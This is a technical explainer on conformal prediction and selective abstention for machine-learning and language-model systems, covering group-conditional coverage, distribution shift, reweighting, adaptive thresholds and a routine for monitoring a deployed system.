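Mondrian groups can't overlap, so a medical question in French can't count towards both a medical group and a French one. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction. They begin with the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − a for every question if and only if

E[f(X) × (covered − (1 − a))] = 0

for every function f of the question X, where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if not. No useful method can satisfy this for all functions, but a builder can choose a limited family of them. If f is always 1, the condition is the ordinary marginal guarantee. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it requires the right coverage within that group.

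The threshold for a question is the sum of one adjustable amount for each group it belongs to. The threshold for a French medical question would be the amount for French plus the amount for medicine. The system tests each option as follows:

1. It assumes that the option is the right answer and adds the new question, with that option's score, to the n calibration questions.
2. It fits the amounts to all n + 1 questions by quantile regression.
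3. It keeps the option if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold for the new question.

With a 90% target, the best fit puts at least 90% of the scores in each group at or below their thresholds, since otherwise raising that group's amount would improve the fit. The regression treats the new question exactly like the others, so the question's right answer has at least a 90% chance of being in the set, whichever group the question belongs to.

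This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, coverage in a group exceeds the target by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of questions).

With 1,000 calibration questions and five groups, the excess coverage is at most 2.5 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of questions. With 20 groups, the limit rises to 40 points for a group that makes up 5% of questions, which no longer rules out sets that contain every option. Reducing that limit to 4 points takes about 10,000 calibration questions. If the regression has more independent parameters than there are calibration questions, it can match every score exactly, and the system then keeps every option.

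The amounts can also depend on numerical features, such as an estimate of how hard the question is.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention helped least where the models were weakest. They tested older image and text classifiers on five datasets, chosen because models tend to learn misleading shortcuts from them. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients without one, who may still be untreated.

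On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more. Results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photographs, accuracy in this group fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some answer rates and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half of the inputs. In the next-worst group, it rose from 77% to 95%.

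Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each answer a margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Abstention removes the answers with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve, most of the remaining answers are right when the curve is centered above zero and confidently wrong when it is centered below zero.

For example, if the center for one group is one standard deviation above zero, 84% of the answers are right, and a confidence threshold of one standard deviation raises accuracy to 96%. If the center for a second group is half a standard deviation below zero, only 31% of the answers are right, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%. Giving the second group its own threshold would not help, because a stricter threshold lowers its accuracy further. The system would need a better confidence score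 or a better model for that group.

Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that minimizes the error of the worst group instead of the average error. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstaining improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets. The method requires group labels during training, but not when the model is used.

### Classes with no coverage behind a good average

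Sharma and Dutta (2026) show in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* that average coverage can hide large failures on particular classes. They tested three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which classify an image by comparing it with text labels. They calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then evaluated the sets on sketches of the same objects.

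Average coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three families, modestly below 90%, but the worst class had zero coverage and between 10% and 12% of classes were below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, a system with true coverage of 90% in every class would almost never fall below 70% in any of them.

The change from photographs to sketches was not the only cause. On new photographs, with no such change, coverage in the worst class was only about 20%. Separate thresholds for each class raised this to between 52% and 55%, but did not help with sketches. The table gives the results for CLIP on sketches:

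| Method | Data from sketches | Average coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds set on photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores | Unlabeled images | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds set on sketches | Labeled images | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage almost to the target, so a builder who checked only the average would have thought the problem was solved. Raising the target to 99.9% increased coverage for CLIP's worst class to only 31%, even though the prediction sets contained 453 labels on average.

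Only labeled sketches made a large difference, and the method needed many of them. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, worst-class coverage reached about 53%. With five or fewer per class, the system had to keep every label, because a 90% target needs at least nine calibration examples in each class.

Coverage of a class on sketches was closely related to the model's accuracy on sketches of that class (a rank correlation of about 0.7) but hardly at all to its accuracy on photographs, so results on photographs were little help in predicting which classes would fail. Larger models were more accurate, but between 10% and 13% of classes still had coverage below 70%.

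Sharma and Dutta also had the system abstain whenever a prediction set contained more than five labels. Coverage on the 47% to 74% of images it still answered was 88% to 90%, close to the target. It achieved this by declining hard images, so it did not help people who needed those images classified.

### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Some recent methods for language models adjust the threshold to each prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) does this to filter claims in long answers. The promised level stays the same for every prompt, whereas one method from Cherian and colleagues varies it by question.

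A small neural network uses a numerical representation of the prompt to predict the highest uncertainty cutoff that would leave only true claims. The system divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then applies a single threshold calibrated on separate data. This makes the filter stricter for prompts on which the model tends to make confident errors.

They tested this on 300 answers in each of eight categories, with an 80% target for answers free of false claims. The table gives some of the results for Mistral 7B, averaged over 100 random splits:

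| Category | One threshold | Adapted to the prompt | Separate threshold for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Average gap from 80%, all eight categories | 3.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

With Gemma 3 12B, the average gap fell from 6.5 to 0.9 points. Separate thresholds came closest to the target for both models, but unlike the adaptive method, they require the category of each prompt.

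The adaptive method's formal guarantee is still only marginal. Its results within each category also varied more across splits than those of the single-threshold method, with standard deviations of about 5 to 6 points for Mistral instead of 3 to 4.5. Some of that variation comes from having only about 90 test answers per category. Both methods removed about 82% of Mistral's true claims.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to sets of sampled answers. A second model scores each sample, and the threshold depends on features of the samples that indicate how hard the question is. They divided the math problems in GSM8K into five groups by difficulty. With Llama 3 8B and a 95% target, the results were:

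| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Conditional method (CFC) | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |

Compared with using one threshold, CFC improved coverage in the worst group by almost nine points and halved the size of the sets. But always keeping a single answer did nearly as well in the worst group and better on average. The conformal correction didn't raise coverage in the worst group, since a threshold learned without it did equally well.

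On TriviaQA with a 70% target, coverage in the worst group was 49.3% with a single threshold and 62.8% with CFC. A more cautious variant reached 69.2%, close to the 68.7% that the learned threshold reached without the correction.

CFC's theorem doesn't fully cover the version in these tests. The theorem applies to the complete set of accepted answers, but the tested version drops any answers sampled after the best-scoring accepted one, even if one of them is correct. With an 80% target on TriviaQA, this version's average coverage was only 76.2%. The cautious variant keeps the complete set and reached 80.1%, but its additional high-confidence theorem bounds only average coverage, not coverage within each group.

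## What happens when the questions or the system change

A system can have a high error rate on some kinds of question even if nothing has changed since calibration. Once people are using it, conditions change, and even the average guarantee may fail. The mix of questions may shift, different answers may become correct, or the system may score the same question differently.

| What changes | Example | What a builder can see without new labels |
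|---|---|---|
| The mix of questions | Users of a help desk for billing start asking about tax law | How the new questions differ from the old ones |
| The right answers | A shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 | Usually nothing |
| The scoring | A new model version, prompt or set of retrieved documents | How the new system scores the old calibration questions |

A change in the correct answers is the hardest to notice. If the answer to a question is no longer "30 days", the model still outputs "30 days" with the same confidence, and the answer rate stays the same. The calibration set doesn't reveal the error either, because its outdated label still marks "30 days" as correct.

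### Abstaining on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) conducted an early study of abstention under a changed mix of questions in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT-base, a small language model, to find answers in passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset the model had not seen, such as one built on news articles.

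The model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a threshold on its probabilities accepted too many wrong answers. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, since the model got many of them right.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. It used only the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included questions from a third dataset, to represent the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. The results, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets, were:

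| Confidence score | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, about two thirds of the improvement came from training a calibrator, and the rest came from including unfamiliar questions in its training. These figures measure only how well each score ranks the answers, because they use whichever threshold gives the stated accuracy on the test questions. Someone who set the threshold on SQuAD alone would have had no assurance of reaching 80% accuracy on the mixture.

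### Reweighting the calibration questions

If only the mix of questions has changed, a builder can restore the conformal guarantee by giving more weight to calibration questions of the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight of a question x as

w(x) = probability of x among new questions / probability of x among calibration questions.

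Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are common and 200 are rare, but half of the new questions are rare. Each common calibration question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each rare one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 500.

For a target of 90%, the threshold is the lowest score such that calibration questions scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new question's weight, which the method assigns to the highest possible score. With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

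The guarantee holds if the weights are correct and the right answers to each question have not changed. The calibration set must also come from a source that includes every kind of new question, since no weight can make up for a kind that never appears. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes similar weights for label shift, where some answers become more common but the questions that go with each answer stay the same.

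Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), which is 640 in this example instead of 1,000. Coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another.

A builder who doesn't know the new mix can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new questions from calibration questions. If the classifier gives a question probability p of being new, that question's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires a batch of new questions, but they don't need labels.

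Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils, each described by five numbers. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, average coverage fell to 82.2%, below the 90% target. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. The test was favorable because there were few variables and the shift had exactly the form assumed by one of the two classifiers they used to estimate the weights.

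To limit selective risk, a builder can thin out the calibration set by rejection sampling, which keeps each question with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, this keeps all 200 rare questions and about 200 of the 800 common ones. If the weights are right, the roughly 400 remaining questions follow the new mix, so the builder can apply the exact binomial bound to their accepted answers.

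Rejection sampling can discard most of the calibration data when some weights are large. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which compares rejection sampling with weighted conformal prediction, includes an example where one group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of 0.99. That corresponds to the group growing from about 0.05% of questions to 1%. Rejection sampling would keep only about 48 of 1,000 calibration questions, although the effective sample size of all 1,000 is about 830 by the usual formula.

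### Why the weights are hard to estimate for text

Weights are harder to estimate for prompts, which can be almost any sequence of words, than for airfoil measurements, each described by five numbers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, argue that estimating them directly from text is infeasible. If the calibration questions look very different from the new ones, a classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, so the calibration questions get weights near zero and the new question gets an enormous one. With a 90% coverage target, the system has to keep every option once the new question's weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration questions' combined weight.

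A classifier may also pick up differences that don't matter. If users of a new app begin every question with "Hi", the classifier can identify the new questions perfectly, even if the model answers them as well as the old ones.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore ask how much coverage a system loses if its weights are only rough guesses. For weights between 0 and 1 that the builder fixes in advance, they prove that

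lost coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if calibration question i and the new question swapped places. It is the largest resulting change in the probability of any event. If the data is exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not weaken the guarantee.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 old questions with d = 0.2 and 100 recent ones with d = 0.01. The bound for different weights is:

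| Weight of old questions | Weight of recent questions | Most coverage the system can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.1 points |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6.8 points |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 point |

Dropping the old questions gives the best bound, but the threshold then depends on only 100 questions and varies more by chance. A compromise is to give older questions steadily less weight. If each question counts 1% less than the one after it, a question 69 places back has about half the weight of the latest.

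The bound covers changes in the right answers as well as in the questions, and it doesn't require an estimate of how the mix has changed. But a builder can't calculate dᵢ without labels for the new questions, so the bound gives a reason to favor recent or similar questions but not an error rate that the builder could promise to users. A stronger version of the bound compares only the scores, so a change in wording that doesn't affect the scores doesn't loosen the bound.

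### Two corrections tested on language models

Lin and colleagues' method converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then trains the classifier on those numbers. It also replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question, so that a single strange prompt cannot force the system to keep every option. This makes the guarantee approximate, with a possible loss of coverage similar to the one in Barber and colleagues' bound.

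The replacement weight still makes the sets larger when few calibration questions are relevant. With an effective size of 25, it makes up between 3.8% and 16.7% of the total weight. When it exceeds 10%, a system with a 90% target keeps every option.

One study tested 16 open models, all now old, on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. It calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% coverage target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. After the correction, median coverage rose for every model, severe shortfalls became less common, and the prediction sets grew modestly.

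Coverage improved most where it had been lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does more than enlarge every prediction set, but enlarging every set could produce the same pattern, because low coverage has more room to rise. Comparing the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage target would help settle this.

Zhou and Cheng (2026) use a simpler kind of weight in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, which covers models that developers keep training on one subject after another. They divide the questions into a few domains and estimate only how common each domain is among the new questions, so they need one weight per domain.

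The method assigns each new question to the domain whose average representation is closest, then corrects the totals for mistakes. Suppose it assigns 90% of medical questions and 20% of legal questions to medicine. If it assigns 550 of 1,000 new questions to medicine and the true number is m, then

0.9m + 0.2(1,000 − m) = 550,

so m is 500. On TriviaQA, which they split into five domains, the estimated counts were off by 1% to 11% on average. On HotpotQA, where the domains overlap more, the error reached 24%.

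The main TriviaQA test used Llama 3.1 8B and made one domain dominate the new questions. Without a correction, coverage fell below the target when most questions were about entertainment, which was hard for the model, and rose above it when most were about geography, which was easier. Reweighting or resampling the calibration questions brought coverage close to the target in both cases. At a 95% target with reweighting, the sets averaged 10.5 answers when entertainment dominated and 4.3 when geography did, so the sets for the harder mix were less useful even with coverage near the target.

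The correction assumes that every new question belongs to a known domain and that questions within each domain are like those in the calibration set. The tests met both conditions by design. A help desk would not meet the first condition if it started to receive questions about tax law and its calibration set had none.

### When the same question gets a different score

Weights can't correct a change in scoring, because the mix of questions may not have changed. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage on the same questions fell from 90% to 74% when the context included other models' unanimous wrong answers.

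A new prompt can cause a similar failure. Suppose the system in the 1,000-question example answers the top three groups, with a selective risk of 8.3%. A new prompt then raises the model's confidence on every question without changing its answers or their ranking by confidence, and the fourth group now passes the old threshold. The answer rate rises from 60% to 80%, and the selective risk rises to 13.8%.

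Here the jump in the answer rate is a warning that can be detected without labels. But a new model version could give equally high confidence scores and be wrong more often, which would leave the answer rate unchanged. A stable answer rate is therefore weak evidence that the old threshold still works.

The remedy is to rerun the calibration questions on the new system and set the threshold again. The old reference answers usually still work, but someone has to grade the new responses against them. Zhou and Cheng generate new calibration answers after every stage of training for this reason. The calibration runs should also use the kind of context the system will receive in deployment, including retrieved documents and messages from other models.

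### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

If the right answers become known soon after the system responds, it can correct itself without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by adjusting the permitted miss rate after each prediction set:

next level = current level + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if not. They use a step size γ of 0.005. With a 10% target, each miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, so later sets are larger, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. The level stays where it is if the system misses once in every ten questions.

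After T questions, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(starting level, 1 − starting level) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof requires no assumptions about the questions. If the level falls below 0, the next set contains every option and can't miss, and if it rises above 1, the next set is empty and must miss. The level therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. Since the level tracks how far the running total of misses is above or below the target, that difference is limited too.

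With a starting level of 10%, the limit on the difference is about 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the limit and speeds up the response to changes, but makes set sizes less stable.

The guarantee applies to the average over the whole period and only loosely limits the misses on any one day. If the level is 10% in the morning and the system receives 200 questions, up to 40 of its sets could miss, or 20%. If the level has drifted up to 30% after an easy week, up to 80 could miss. A system that showed every option on nine days and an empty set on the tenth would still meet the long-run guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than those for milder departures from exchangeability.

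In practice, the method does better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%, within the range expected by chance. The ordinary method's coverage strayed far from 90% on the four stocks they show in detail, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but they chose those four because the ordinary method clearly failed on them.

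This method suits a system that forecasts events better than one that answers general questions, because most users of a language model never supply the right answer. Forecasts of stock prices, by contrast, can be checked every day.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Lee and colleagues' method, ExAUL, needs only a thumbs up or down on each answer the system shows. It aims to keep selective risk within a limit over a whole stream of questions, even if the questions change in arbitrary ways.

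The system starts with a list of 1,000 possible thresholds, all equally likely, and repeats these steps:

1. It draws a threshold at random.
2. It answers if the confidence score is at or above that threshold, and abstains otherwise.
3. If it answered, the user rates the answer.
4. It calculates the loss for every threshold whose result it can now work out, and makes thresholds with high losses less likely.

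One rating shows what would have happened at many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.7 gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have shown the same wrong answer. If the system abstains instead, it learns only that every threshold above 0.7 would have abstained too. Lee and colleagues call this inference about other thresholds "feedback unlocking". With 1,000 thresholds, the theoretical limit on the system's losses while learning would be about 32 times as high without it.

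A right answer has a loss of 0. With a 10% limit and 30,000 questions, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.994 and an abstention has a loss of 0.105. Answering therefore has a lower expected loss than abstaining when the chance of an error is below about 10.6%, which is almost the cost rule. As a result, the best fixed threshold under this loss can be stricter than the limit requires. In the 1,000-question example, the system would answer only two groups with that threshold, although a 10% limit allows three.

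The formal bound tightens slowly. With 1,000 thresholds, a 60% answer rate and 95% confidence, it allows selective risk to exceed the limit by about 12 percentage points after 30,000 questions and about 2 points after a million.

The measured results were better than that, but they depended on the mix. Lee and colleagues tested streams of 60,000 questions that combined TriviaQA with the harder NQ, with a 10% limit on selective risk. When the two kinds were mixed throughout the stream, the results were:

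| Share of questions from NQ | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

Selective risk was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions (NQ) and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, regardless of the mix. The method does not guarantee the 10% limit for each dataset separately. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with the same limit, selective risk fell gradually to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention.

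A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback on these datasets by comparing each answer with the reference. Its judgments matched people's on about 92% of a sample of NQ responses. Real users usually have no reference answer, may approve a false answer that sounds plausible, and often give no rating. The method also has to show some answers below its usual threshold to find out whether a lower threshold would be safe, and showing them may be unacceptable in a hospital.

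### A routine for checking a system in use

User ratings alone are therefore a poor basis for claiming that a limit still holds. A builder can instead pay for a small, steady supply of reliable labels:

1. Record every question, answer and confidence score, with the versions of the model, prompt and document collection that produced them.
2. Each week, draw a random sample of the answers users saw, and have a person grade them against current facts without seeing the scores.
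3. Compare the number of errors with the limit on selective risk.
4. Grade a smaller random sample of withheld answers, to check whether the threshold has become too strict.
5. Run a fixed set of questions through the system every day. If the answers or scores change more than usual, the provider may have updated the model without notice.
6. After any change to the model, prompt, retrieval or confidence score, rerun and regrade the calibration questions and choose a new threshold before users see the new version. Then start the weekly count again.

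The sample in step 2 must be random. Complaints show only the errors users noticed, and the most recent answers may all come from one busy afternoon.

With a 5% limit and 200 graded answers, the exact binomial test leads to these conclusions at 95% confidence:

| Errors in 200 answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Selective risk is below 5% |
| 5 to 15 | The sample is too small to tell |
| 16 or more | Selective risk is above 5% |

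Many weeks will fall in the middle row, because a system with a true risk of 3% has only a 28% chance of making 4 errors or fewer in a given week. If nothing has changed, the builder can combine four weeks into a sample of 800. That sample supports the 5% limit if it contains 29 errors or fewer, and the same system would pass this test about 87% of the time. The builder should fix the schedule in advance, because checking after every answer and stopping when the count looks good would make the result look better than it is.

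Weekly tests also produce false alarms. If the true risk stayed at exactly 5%, the chance of at least one week with 16 or more errors in a year would be 91%. Dividing a 5% chance of a false alarm among the 52 weeks raises the alarm level from 16 to 22 errors, but the test then reacts more slowly. If the true risk doubled to 10%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be 35% instead of 86%, though it would reach about 82% within four weeks.

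When an alarm sounds, the builder should raise the threshold or stop answering the affected questions, then compare each topic's error rate with its rate at calibration. If these rates haven't changed, only the mix of topics has, and reweighting the old calibration set may be enough. If the rate within a topic has risen, reweighting by topic won't fix it, and the builder has to check for outdated reference answers and unannounced model updates, and calibrate again on newly labelled questions.
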